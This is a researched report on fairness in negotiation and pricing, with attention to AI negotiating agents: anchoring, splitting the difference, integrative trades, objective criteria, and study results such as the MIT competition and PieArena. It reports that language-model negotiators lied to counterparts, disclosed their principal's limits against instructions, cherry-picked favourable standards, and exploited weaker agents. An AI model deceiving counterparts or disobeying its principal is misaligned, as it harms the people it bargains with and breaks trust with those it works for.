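Whether individual prices look like a discount to most customers depends on the price they are compared with. Under individual prices, 63% of customers would pay less than the single price of $327, but all would pay more than the old price of $99. Compared with the single price, individual prices would cut customers' total gain by 25%, because those who valued the service most would pay far more, in one case $6,292.

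ZipRecruiter's managers wouldn't charge more than $499, partly because they feared losing customers' goodwill. With that cap, individual prices would bring in 8% more revenue than the flat $327 price, while customers' total gain would fall by only 2%. In a second experiment, capped individual prices earned $41.59 per prospective customer, compared with $37.79 at a flat $249, though chance might explain the difference.

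The flat $249 is easier to defend by the public's standard than it looks, because the customers were new and had no claim to the old $99, and other firms in the industry charged similar prices. The individual prices are harder to defend because they depended on what each business seemed willing to pay. But ZipRecruiter doesn't publish its prices, so most customers would never have known that others paid less, and the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if they had.

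*Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a 28-month experiment with more than 50,000 customers who had bought something and later saw the same retailer selling it for less. Some received a catalogue with deep discounts and others received one with shallow discounts. Among customers who had recently paid a higher price, the deep discounts reduced later orders by 14.8%. Xie cites this figure as a warning to firms that personalise prices. According to Time, 34% of those who saw the deep discounts never ordered again, compared with 27% of those who saw the shallow ones.

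The reaction was strongest among the retailer's best customers, and it spread to products whose prices hadn't changed. Anderson and Simester estimate that the firm lost about $155,000 in profit, and found the same effect at a second firm. Customers reacted this way without any price increase, because a later discount made the price they had paid look bad. The same thing happens when two people compare the terms an AI agent gave them.

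We can combine the two results in a rough calculation, though they come from different markets. If individual prices earn 19% more on today's sale and every customer then cuts later orders by 14.8%, the firm loses overall when those later orders would otherwise have been worth more than about 1.3 times today's sale. A supplier that sells to the same shops every week is far above that threshold. Someone selling one car to a stranger has no later orders to lose, so that seller has no reason to follow the rule out of fear of losing them.

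Other studies found weaker reactions. *Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies* used data from a firm that had tried several pricing schemes, and found that demand was higher when prices varied more with demand, with the average price held constant. Customers may mind less when a price changes for everyone, because they can wait for a lower price. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, people were less likely to buy when charged more than another customer, but price differences did not antagonise customers in general.

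Recent arguments about personalised pricing concern what sellers would do with better data. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, says that personalised pricing in practice looks more like discounts for people who would otherwise not buy. An article in The Sling counters that a shopper who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs, and is charged $2.65, is no better off for having bought them. In ZipRecruiter's data, most customers would pay less under personalised pricing than under the best single price, which supports the CCIA. But the share of prospective customers who buy would be about 12% under either scheme, so the lower prices would not have brought in more customers overall.

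Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how the public reacts comes more from controversies than from measurements. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) cites concern that a company's AI tools could set individual fares up to each customer's "pain point", and a December 2025 dispute over algorithmic pricing at Instacart, the grocery delivery service. In the first case, people objected before the tools had set any such fares. Sellers seem to expect this kind of response, since in the laboratory experiment they avoided charging people different prices when everyone could see the prices.

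## Extreme first offers and splitting the difference

An agent that follows the reference rule knows its price before the negotiation starts, whereas most hagglers reach a price by trading offers and often meet halfway. The halfway point depends on the opening offers, which each party can set wherever it likes, so it isn't necessarily fair even if it looks fair.

### How much a first offer moves the price

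*Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In a negotiation, the first offer can act as the anchor. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First offers as anchors*, found in three experiments that whichever party made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome. The first offer also strongly predicted the final price.

Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. One is that people adjust from the anchor but usually stop too soon, at the first number that seems plausible. The other is that a high price makes people think of reasons that would justify it, such as a car's low mileage. Either way, as *Precious Property or Magnificent Money?* explains, the counteroffer carries the effect into the final price, because the parties tend to settle somewhere between the two offers. If a high opening leads a buyer to counter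 at $8,800 instead of $8,500, the midpoint rises by $150 on top of whatever the high opening adds directly.

*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest review, combining 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Making the first offer improved a party's terms by 0.42 in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Opening ambitiously instead of moderately improved them by 1.14. According to IMD's *The start of the deal*, these effects mean that first movers come out ahead in about 60% of negotiations and that ambitious offers beat moderate ones about 75% of the time.

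However, the advantage of moving first may not be real. Researchers are more likely to publish striking results, and four methods of correcting for this gave estimates of the advantage between −0.13 and 0.32. The correlation between the size of the opening offer and the final terms, originally 0.62, shrank under some corrections but remained clearly positive. The size of the opening offer therefore seems to matter more than who makes it. Moving first can even hurt a party that knows little about the other side. For example, a seller who opens at $8,700 loses at least $100 if the buyer was about to offer $8,800.

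In the meta-analysis, ambitious openings also made a deal less likely (−0.42) and left the other side less satisfied (−0.40), though the first figure comes from only seven studies. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* reports Max Bazerman's objection that first-offer studies have sometimes left out talks that ended without agreement. Bazerman adds that participants in experiments may be keener to agree than real negotiators are.

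In one of Petrowsky and colleagues' own experiments, 1,052 people played the buyer of a pharmaceutical plant and could pay at most $25 million. The seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. Higher openings led to higher counteroffers, but buyers also thought the talks more likely to fail and expected a worse relationship with the seller. Anger explained much of this damage. The experiment did not support the idea that high prices make people think of reasons to pay them, since buyers who faced higher openings reported thinking less about the plant's benefits. But people may not notice such thoughts in themselves.

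The best evidence on the trade-off comes from eBay, where sellers can post a list price and invite offers. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum* (2023) examined 26 million of these negotiations. Lower first offers from buyers led to lower prices but more failed negotiations. The best balance was a first offer of about 80% of the list price, though this ranged from 33% to 95% depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing the deal. According to an ESMT Berlin press release on the study (2023), the risk of failure rises steadily as offers fall from 90% to 20% of the list price. Below 20% it stays the same, presumably because sellers no longer take the offer seriously.

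### Why the midpoint attracts agreement

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the attraction of midpoints in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with the idea of a *focal point*, an option that stands out as the obvious choice. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. It is the best place to meet only because each person expects the other to think of it.

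The parties in the car sale have a similar problem, because every price between their two limits can be an equilibrium. A seller who has come down to the midpoint can plausibly stop there. If the seller goes $50 lower, there is no obvious reason to stop at the new price, and the buyer will expect more concessions. Simple fractions of the list price seem to have some of the same effect. According to ESMT Berlin, an eBay buyer facing a $100 list price is more likely to reach a deal after offering $50 than after offering $51.

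In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) looked for offers that split the difference in seven very different markets. For each offer from the third onwards, they calculated how far the party had moved from its own last offer towards the other side's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. In all seven markets, the distribution of these fractions had a spike at 0.5, which is an exact split.

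| Market | Negotiations | Offers that split the difference | Rise in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, sold between businesses (US) | 21,734 | 18% | 12.0 |
| Injury claims against an insurer (US) | 74,356 | 4% | 21.9 |
| Street bargaining on a TV game show (Spain) | 204 | 14% | 15.1 |
| Auto rickshaw rides (Jaipur, India) | 2,058 | 19% | 5.7 |
| Homes (Colorado) | 176 | 8% | 15.8 |
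| Import tariffs (1950–51) | 44,048 | 17% | 6.8 |
| eBay | 6,976,776 | 12% | 8.5 |

The last column compares these offers with others, after adjusting for the size of the concession. The results for rickshaws and homes could be due to chance. In most of the markets, people were more likely to accept an exact split than an offer slightly better for them, which is hard to explain unless they see the midpoint as special. The published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), adds that the other side is less likely to walk away after an offer to split the difference.

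Splitting the difference is common but not universal. In the used-car data, buyers making the third offer moved 39% of the way towards the seller on average, and sellers replying to them moved 18%. Many negotiations end before a third offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied over 25 million eBay listings and found that a third of bargaining interactions ended in immediate agreement.

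After one party split the difference, the other was more likely to do so next, by 12.5 percentage points on eBay and 14.4 in injury claims. Used-car dealers showed no such effect. However, sellers were less likely to propose the midpoint after an extremely low offer from the buyer.

Keniston and colleagues suggest that people see this midpoint as fair, even though they don't know the surplus, because each side reasons from what the other has refused. Suppose the car buyer turns down $10,000 and offers $8,500, which the seller refuses. Any buyer with a limit below $10,000 would have turned down the seller's offer, while one with a higher limit might have accepted. The seller therefore can't credibly insist that the buyer would pay more than $10,000. By the same reasoning, the buyer can't credibly insist that the seller would take less than $8,500. The range between the two offers is the largest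 surplus that either side can argue for, and the midpoint divides it equally.

### Two different midpoints

The midpoint of the offers can differ from the midpoint of the reservation values. If the seller will accept no less than $8,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $10,000, a price of $9,000 splits the surplus equally. Suppose the buyer opens at $8,500 and always agrees to meet halfway. A seller who opens at $10,000 gets $9,250, and one who opens at $11,000 gets $9,750. If the seller opens at *s* and the buyer at *b*, the price is (*s* + *b*)/2, so each extra dollar in the seller's opening offer raises the price by 50 cents.

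This continues until the talks break down. If the seller opens at $11,500, the midpoint is $10,000 and the buyer gains nothing from the deal. If the seller opens any higher, a buyer who meets halfway would have to pay more than the car is worth to them. Real buyers would often leave well before the opening offer got that high.

The two midpoints coincide only when the seller opens as far above its own limit as the buyer opens below theirs. The buyer's $8,500 offer is $1,500 below their limit, so a seller exaggerating equally would open at $9,500, which is $1,500 above its $8,000 limit. The price is then $9,000, as it is if both exaggerate by $3,000 and open at $11,000 and $7,000. The convention is fair between parties who exaggerate equally, but neither can check whether the other has done so because each limit is hidden.

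A negotiator who tries to be fair from the start does worst. If the buyer works out that $9,000 is an equal split, offers it, and then agrees to split the difference with a seller asking $11,000, the price is $10,000. The seller takes the whole surplus, even though splitting the difference looks like a compromise.

Exaggeration also benefits a party in a sealed-bid double auction, but a party that exaggerates too much there loses the sale at once. Exaggeration is less risky in haggling because a haggler can usually retreat. If the seller opens at $11,000 instead of $10,000, the gain from a sale rises from $1,250 to $1,750, so the higher opening is better for the seller unless it loses more than 29% of the sales that the lower one would have made.

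By a standard conversion of the meta-analysis result, if 90% of talks with moderate openings end in a deal, about 81% of those with ambitious openings do. That is a loss of 10% of sales, well below 29%. The calculation is rough because the studies compared openings of many sizes, and Bazerman's warning about experiments also applies. Still, it suggests that a seller who cares only about this one sale should often open high, even though the extra failed talks waste money the two parties could have shared.

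Extreme first offers can lose their advantage over a series of deals. *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* describes a study in which people who moved first with extreme offers left their counterparts less willing to negotiate with them again. These first movers also earned less overall in simulated markets, because their talks took longer and failed more often. *Winning a battle but losing the war* cites a finding that experienced negotiators made larger profits, but not when they had a reputation for grabbing as much as they could. A widely used AI agent with a predictable style could quickly acquire such a reputation.

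### How language models open and concede

An AI agent that isn't told what to offer first will choose its own opening offer. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four small OpenAI models on a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier experiment. The asking price was $240,000, the seller's private limit was $225,000, and the buyer's was $235,000. Each model bargained against a copy of itself 100 times.

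The median price between people was $230,000, the middle of the bargaining range. The median was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, which left the seller with no gain, $226,300 for o4-mini, and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Models playing the buyer anchored at $225,000. As sellers, three of the four often revealed their limit early, although they were instructed not to. Shah and colleagues estimated each side's anchor by fitting a curve to its offers, so the anchor describes that side's general position better than its literal first offer.

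They then changed the parties' alternatives and deadlines. Under most theories of bargaining this should affect the price, but it mostly didn't. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides, the median price was $235,000 whether the seller was in a strong position or a weak one. With GPT-4o-mini it was $225,000 in both cases. Sellers using o4-mini got a higher price in a weak position ($235,000) than in a strong one ($226,300). A principal who used one of these models would have got an extreme division that reflected neither fairness nor bargaining power.

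These are small models, but in some larger ones the final price is strongly correlated with the opening offer. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that were available in late 2025. In one experiment, a model played both sides of 100 sales, and the seller always made the first offer. The seller's limit was between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's was between 60 and 80. With both prices expressed as positions between the two limits, the correlation between the opening and final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

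They take this as evidence of anchoring, but the measure can mislead. If every seller opened at 50 and every sale closed at 48, the two positions would still be correlated, because the limits vary from one sale to the next. To show that opening offers affect final prices, an experimenter would have to assign the openings at random, as Petrowsky and colleagues did with people.

In the same sales, sellers' opening offers clustered on 50 and other multiples of five, whatever their limit was. A seller who opens at 50 is asking for 30 more than a limit of 20, but only 10 more than a limit of 40. Splitting the difference would therefore give very different shares to principals who had chosen the same model and the same instructions.

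The division also changed with the amount at stake. When Ríos and colleagues widened the gap between the limits from 10 to 90, the seller had the advantage at small gaps and the buyer at large ones. The advantage shifted at a gap of about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because the models open at prices that sound normal and don't raise them enough when the buyer can afford much more.

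The split also depends on which model is on the other side. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, the buyer's share differed between companies' models even when each model negotiated with a copy of itself. When leading models from different companies negotiated with each other, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. As a seller, Google's model kept 48% of the surplus, while Alibaba's kept 27%. In the car sale, those shares would mean prices of $8,960 and $8,540.

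Conversation is part of the cause. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, while Google's stronger models shifted in the seller's favour. The models also took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The strongest models took the most rounds but created more value, apparently because they used rejected proposals to search for better contracts. An agent that concedes slowly may therefore be looking for a better contract as well as trying to wear the other side down.

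### What restraint costs the principal

Suppose the car seller wants a fair agent and is considering three rules. The agent could refuse to open above a figure it can defend, give less weight to extreme offers from the buyer, or offer the midpoint of the two estimated limits. The table shows the price when a buyer with a $10,000 limit opens at $8,500 or at $7,000 and is willing to meet halfway.

| Seller's agent | Buyer opens at $8,500 | Buyer opens at $7,000 |
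|---|---|---|
| Opens at $11,000 and meets halfway | $9,750 | $9,000 |
| Opens at a defensible $9,500 and meets halfway | $9,000 | $8,250 |
| Opens at $9,500 and treats any offer below $8,500 as $8,500 | $9,000 | $9,000 or no sale |
| Offers the estimated midpoint and stays there | $9,000 or no sale | $9,000 or no sale |

Suppose the highest price the agent can justify from recent sales is $9,500. Opening there instead of at $11,000 costs the principal $750 against either buyer, half the reduction in the opening price. A buyer who never moves is a greater danger. If the buyer stays at $8,500 and the agent keeps offering the midpoint, the agent's price falls to $9,000, then $8,750, then $8,625. An agent that opens modestly has little room for this, so it should make a second concession only after the buyer has made one.

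In Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, opening first gave no advantage when the other party focused on information that contradicted the offer, such as the opener's alternatives or limit. A selling agent can do something similar by deciding in advance that no serious buyer would start below $8,500. If a buyer offers $7,000, the agent calculates the midpoint as though the offer were $8,500. A designer should probably put this cutoff in ordinary code, since Ríos and colleagues cite evidence that telling a language model to reason step by step does not eliminate anchoring.

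The rule protects the principal from a buyer who exaggerates, but it can lose a buyer who really can't pay much. If the buyer's limit is $8,700, a sale would create $700 of surplus, and an agent that insists on $9,000 loses all of it. The agent could accept anything above $8,000 at the last moment, but a buyer who knew this would wait, as with Shea and Yu's system.

Offering the midpoint of the estimated limits, $9,000, aims directly at an equal split. Against a buyer who opens at $8,500, the agent gets $750 less than it would by opening at $11,000. The rule works only if the agent refuses to move, since meeting the buyer halfway would lower the price to $8,750. Refusing to move also has a drawback, because many people expect a concession, and an agent with none left to make can't benefit from the extra appeal of an offer that splits the difference.

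The buyer can also manipulate this estimate. As when agents state their limits outright, the buyer gains 50 cents for every dollar by which they make their limit look lower. An agent that infers the buyer's limit from their offers is therefore exposed to the same tactic as one that splits the difference between offers. It would do better to rely on evidence the buyer can't control, such as what other people have paid for similar cars.

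A defensible opening works best when the agent also discounts extreme offers. Against the buyer who starts at $7,000, this combination gets $9,000 if the buyer agrees, the same as an extreme opening would. It earns less only against the buyer who starts at $8,500. There the principal gives up $750 that an aggressive agent would have gained because the buyer was reasonable.

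## Enlarging the surplus and appealing to objective criteria

When price is the only issue, every dollar an agent leaves to the counterpart comes from its own principal. Most contracts also settle things like delivery and payment dates. The parties rarely care about all of these equally, so an agent can sometimes improve the terms for both sides.

### A trade worth 20 points to each side

Suppose a retailer and a supplier have to settle how fast the supplier delivers and how soon the retailer pays. The retailer values getting its way on delivery at 70 points and on payment at 30. The supplier needs cash, so it values payment at 70 and delivery at 30. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points, half of 70 plus half of 30. If the retailer gets its way on delivery and the supplier on payment, each gets 70.

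*Integrative bargaining* is negotiation that raises the surplus by trading issues the parties value differently. Harvard Business School Press' *Negotiation* treats it as one of two basic types. The other is distributive negotiation, in which the parties divide a fixed amount, as in the car sale.

Splitting the difference on both issues wastes 40 points here. Suppose the retailer gets a fraction *x* of what it wants on delivery and *y* on payment. The retailer gains 70*x* + 30*y*, and the supplier gains 30(1 − *x*) + 70(1 − *y*). The total, 100 + 40(*x* − *y*), is largest when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. An agent that settles delivery halfway before it mentions payment has already lost part of the possible gain, so it should discuss both issues before fixing either.

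A selfish agent has as much reason to look for this trade as a generous one, but it would also try to keep the gain for itself. If the contract also includes a price, the retailer's agent could propose the trade and ask for a discount worth 20 points. The retailer would then get 90 points and the supplier 50. The retailer would have taken the whole benefit of the trade, and the supplier could not complain of being worse off than if they had met halfway.

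### The negotiator's dilemma

The parties can find the trade only if at least one of them learns what the other cares about. Sharing that information helps to create value but leaves whoever shares it open to exploitation, a difficulty that David Lax and James Sebenius called the *negotiator's dilemma* in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986).

Suppose the supplier says that it needs early payment. The retailer can pretend to care just as much about paying late, and then offer to meet halfway on payment in return for everything it wants on delivery. The retailer gets 70 + 15 = 85 points, and the supplier gets 35. The table gives the retailer's points first.

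| | Supplier reveals its priorities | Supplier hides them |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer reveals its priorities | 70, 70 | 35, 85 |
| Retailer hides them | 85, 35 | 50, 50 |

Whatever the supplier does, the retailer gets more by hiding its priorities, and the same holds for the supplier. If both hide their priorities, each gets 50 when they could have had 70. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

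In Liu's simulations, an agent that stated its principal's limit lost the entire gain. Real negotiations are usually less stark, because a party can reveal its priorities without revealing its reservation value. For example, a supplier can say that payment matters more than delivery without saying how little it would accept.

An agent can also learn the other side's priorities by offering two packages that its own principal values equally. The retailer could offer to pay early in return for everything it wants on delivery, or to pay late and take four sevenths of what it wants on delivery. Both packages are worth 70 to the retailer. The first package is worth 70 to the supplier and the second only about 13, so the supplier's choice shows which issue it cares about more.

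The danger of sharing also depends on what the counterpart can do with the information. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, language models that receive a counterpart's preferences describe them accurately and early in their reasoning but don't reliably get better deals. A principal could share its priorities fairly safely with such a model, but it usually can't tell which model it is facing, and a later version may use the information better.

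### Giving the other side a reason

Negotiators who enlarge the surplus still have to divide it. Roger Fisher and William Ury's 1981 negotiation guide, *Getting to Yes*, advises them to settle conflicts over its division by *objective criteria*, meaning standards that don't depend on what either party wants. The book's suggestions, as listed in University of Utah College of Law's *Using Principled Negotiation to Resolve Disagreements*, include market value, precedent, cost estimates, professional standards and legal rulings. The reference prices that people use to judge fairness are criteria of this kind.

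*Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* applies the idea to an insurance claim for a wrecked car. The insurer loses every dollar the owner gains, so they have nothing to trade. They can still agree to use the "blue book" price from a published guide to car values, and stop arguing about what the car was worth.

An objective criterion can give a loyal agent a reason to concede. Suppose a car seller's agent is asking for $9,500, and the buyer produces listings of similar cars at $8,800. The agent can lower its price and show the listings to the seller, who can check them. If the agent had instead lowered its price because the buyer kept refusing, the buyer would have learned to keep refusing.

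Market prices are especially persuasive because they also reflect the buyer's alternatives. A buyer who can easily get a similar car for $8,800 won't pay much more for this one, so even a seller's agent with no interest in fairness should lower its price. Precedent or professional custom has less influence on such an agent, unless the counterpart would walk away over it.

The weakness of this method is that a dispute usually has several reasonable criteria, as the Utah page acknowledges. Suppose a guide values the car at $9,600 from a dealer, $9,000 in a private sale and $8,200 as a trade-in. The seller's agent can cite the first figure and the buyer's agent the last, and both are real market prices. A language model can look up dozens of standards within seconds and mention only the one that suits its principal.

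The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing on the criterion before either looks up the number. A designer can also test for it by having an agent sell the car in one run and buy the same car in another. If the agent cites the forecourt price when selling and the part-exchange price when buying, it is choosing its standard to suit its side.

### Splitting what the agreement adds

Barry Nalebuff proposes splitting the pie equally as a criterion for every negotiation. The pie is the surplus the parties create by agreeing, not the total they receive. Rhodes House's *split the pie* gives his example of two savers. Anju would earn $50 in interest alone, and Bharat, who has four times as much money, would earn $400. If they pool their $25,000, they qualify for a 3% rate and earn $750, so the pie is the extra $300.

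Most people propose that each saver earn 3%, which gives Anju $150 and Bharat $600. Nalebuff replies that the negotiation is about the extra $300 they earn by cooperating. Neither can get any of it without the other, so he argues that each should get $150 of it. Added to the $50 and $400 they would earn alone, this gives Anju $200 and Bharat $550.

The rule can give the two sides unequal totals. *A kinder, gentler deal*, in strategy+business, retells another of Nalebuff's examples, in which Alice and Bob can have a 12-slice pizza if they agree how to divide it. Otherwise Alice gets four slices and Bob gets two. An agreement adds six slices, three for each, so Alice should get seven and Bob five.

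Bharat's agent could accept the rule without being disloyal, since $550 is $150 more than Bharat would earn alone, and holding out for $600 risks that gain. But "the same rate for every saver", which banks apply every day, is also an objective criterion, and Bharat's agent will prefer it while Anju's agent will prefer Nalebuff's rule.

Nalebuff goes further, claiming that both sides, correctly understood, always have equal power. This is plausible only when neither can be replaced. Suppose a third saver, Chitra, has the same money as Anju and would also earn $50 alone. Bharat can now get $550 by pooling with Chitra, so a deal with Anju adds only $150 to what Anju and Bharat could get otherwise. Splitting that $150 equally gives Anju $125 in total. Chitra can then offer Bharat better terms, which reduces what a deal with Anju adds. This continues until whoever gets the deal earns barely more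 than $50. Every step follows the rule, yet Bharat ends up with almost the whole $300. Like the formal bargaining solutions, the rule takes each party's alternatives as given.

Agreeing on the rule in advance can ease the negotiator's dilemma. Suppose the car seller has a set of winter tyres worth $100 to the seller and $500 to the buyer. A seller who learns how much the buyer wants them might demand $450, so the buyer may prefer not to mention them. If the two have already agreed to split the gain equally, the tyres cost $300, and each gains $200 if either brings them up.

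The buyer can still bring the price down to $200 by claiming that the tyres are worth only $300. So the agreement gives both parties a reason to reveal that a trade is possible, but each still has a reason to understate how much they gain from it.

### What warmth earned in the MIT competition

The MIT-led competition, in which AI agents held over 180,000 negotiations, offers some evidence on whether a considerate manner leaves the principal worse off. In the final round, each of 197 agents negotiated with every other agent in both roles. The negotiation over a chair concerned only price, while those over a job and a tenancy each involved several issues. The organisers had a language model score every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and separately for dominance, meaning how firmly the agent pressed its own interests.

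Warmer agents did better on average in all these negotiations. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose instructions said that only winning mattered. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above everything else and to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

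Warm agents created more value because they closed more deals, and there is no sign that they found better trades. In the job negotiation, a completed deal was worth about 4,290 points to the two sides combined, regardless of how warm the agents were, while an impasse left them with 1,000.

Warm agents usually gave away slightly more in the deals they reached. In the tenancy negotiation, an agent that scored 50 points higher for warmth earned about 90 fewer points per completed deal. But it failed to reach a deal less often, so it earned about 225 more points per negotiation, on an average of 1,900. Dominance helped most in the chair negotiation, where a dominance score 50 points higher went with a gain of about $3 more, on an average of about $28. It made no clear difference to what agents earned in the tenancy negotiation.

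These effects are modest, with warmth and dominance together explaining about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned. Entrants chose their own instructions, so warm agents may also have differed in other ways. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Many entrants seem to have expected the opposite result, since those who took part in both rounds tended to make their agents colder and more dominant for the second.

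The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out its objectives, the importance of each issue and when it should walk away. It kept this analysis to itself and still ranked near the top for value created and counterpart satisfaction. The agent that won value by tricking its counterparts into revealing information left them among the least satisfied.

Warmth also does not guarantee a fair division. "Therapist 2.0" used friendliness to get more for itself, and this worked partly because the other agents were free to leave. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. The incentive to be warm therefore protects a supplier with only one customer less than the competition's averages suggest.

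### AI agents against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with students from MBA negotiation courses at an American business school. In a job negotiation with several issues, which tested how well pairs could find trades, 23 pairs of students reached 87.4% of the largest possible surplus on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96.0%, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents 80.0%, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75.4%.

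Zhu and colleagues then added software that made each agent track what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.0%, and no model remained significantly worse than the students. GPT-5 barely changed because it had little left to gain. When an agent misses these trades, its principal loses money that the counterpart does not gain, so this kind of improvement creates no conflict between loyalty and fairness.

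GPT-5 also bargained against the students directly. In the first exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in the 68 sessions in the main analysis. An agent that did as well for the car buyer would pay about $8,790. In the second exercise, a job negotiation with several issues, GPT-5 got 46.2% and the students 53.8% across 40 sessions, a difference that could be due to chance.

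The split was more even in the second exercise, which had several issues, but the students had also received coaching on this kind of negotiation just before it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the coaching from that of the extra issues.

When the models negotiated with each other, they often lied more if price was the only issue than if there were several. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 46.8% in price negotiations and 6.4% in multi-issue ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 50.4% and 23.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments about price rest largely on things the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency or a rival quote. If they are right, an agent that must support its price with a published guide or an invoice would have fewer opportunities to lie.

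Lying also went with a larger share. When the difference between an agent's lie rate and its counterpart's was one standard deviation higher, the agent took about 1.9 percentage points more of the surplus. When the difference in reputation was one standard deviation higher, the agent took 1.8 points less. AI judges scored both lies and reputation, and Zhu and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings. On the car's $2,000 surplus, 1.9 points is only $38, but a firm that compares agents only by the share they win would still tend to select the less honest ones.

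### Strong agents and envy

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues asked whether agents that succeed individually also produce good results for both sides. They had nine versions of language models and some simpler programs divide sets of items that each side valued differently. They treated the choice of a model as a move in a larger game, looked for that game's equilibria, and measured each agent's *regret*, or how much its principal could have gained by switching to another model.

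They measured fairness by *envy-freeness*, which means that neither side would rather have what the other got. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't require comparing one party's points with the other's. The trade between the retailer and the supplier passes, since each values its own half of the deal at 70 and the other's at 30.

But the test also allows quite unequal deals. If the retailer gets everything it wants on delivery and two sevenths of what it wants on payment, it scores about 79 points and the supplier scores 50. The supplier would also score 50 with the retailer's share, so it has no reason to envy the retailer.

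OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total gain and fairness, and they were also the hardest to exploit. So an agent can treat its counterpart well without being easy to exploit. Accommodating the other side is riskier for an agent that can't resist pressure. For example, a rigid program called "Tough" exposed consistent weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

Results are less favourable when agents differ in ability. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, bargained over treaties and set shared budgets. More capable agents increased the joint gain but also extracted more from weaker counterparts. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models, though differences in ability affected treaty bargaining less than the other two games.

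The weaker side may therefore lose even as the surplus grows. If a more capable agent for the retailer raises the total from 100 to 140 points, the supplier needs about 36% of the new total to match the 50 points it would have had from an equal split of the original 100. A 30% share would give it only 42 points.

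## Fair conduct or fair outcome when negotiators are unequal

A retailer's agent can take 70% of the surplus in a deal with a weaker supplier without lying, threatening anyone or breaking a promise. The supplier still has a complaint under a standard of outcome fairness, but not under procedural fairness, provided that honest, uncoerced bargaining is enough to make the result fair.

### When a procedure makes its result fair

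John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedure in *A Theory of Justice*. Dividing a cake is an example of perfect procedural justice. We know that equal slices are fair, and we can get them by having the person who cuts the cake take the last slice. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. We know the right result is to convict only the guilty, but even a careful trial sometimes reaches the wrong verdict. Gambling is an example of pure procedural justice. No distribution of winnings is correct in itself, so whatever the players end up with is fair as long as the bets were fair.

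If bargaining is like gambling, a seller who bargains honestly and gets $9,900 for the car has done nothing wrong. Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if people are entitled to what they own and exchange it without force or fraud, the result is just, however unequal it is.

In his gambling example, Rawls assumed that the players bet voluntarily and don't cheat, but also that the bets have zero expectation of gain, so nobody can count on winning. The nearest equivalent in bargaining is that neither side can expect the larger share in advance. Honest bargaining between a strong agent and a weak one fails this condition, much as a bet on a loaded coin does even if nobody interferes with the toss.

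Negotiation differs from chess, where we don't call a game unfair just because the better player expects to win. People play chess partly to find out who is better, which is not why they sell cars. An AI negotiator's skill also belongs to the model, and a principal may have it only because they paid for a better subscription.

### How procedure affects acceptance

People accept very unequal results from some procedures. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) ran bargaining games involving lotteries. Players found lotteries that gave both sides the same prospects about as acceptable as an equal split, even though these lotteries would leave one player with much more than the other. Bolton and colleagues concluded that the fairness of a procedure is distinct from the fairness of an allocation, though the two are linked.

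In the car sale, tossing a coin between $8,000 and $10,000 would be such a lottery. The average price is $9,000, and the loser gains nothing. The experiment supports procedures that give both sides an equal chance, so it only weakly supports bargaining in which one side has the better agent.

*Procedural justice in negotiation*, by Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler, reports two studies of how negotiators' views of the fairness of the process related to how much money they got and what they thought of the result. People who found the process fairer were more enthusiastic about the agreement and thought they were more likely to keep to it. A fair process made no difference to the money when the parties had little to trade, but it was associated with more integrative bargaining when they had more room for trades that benefit both sides.

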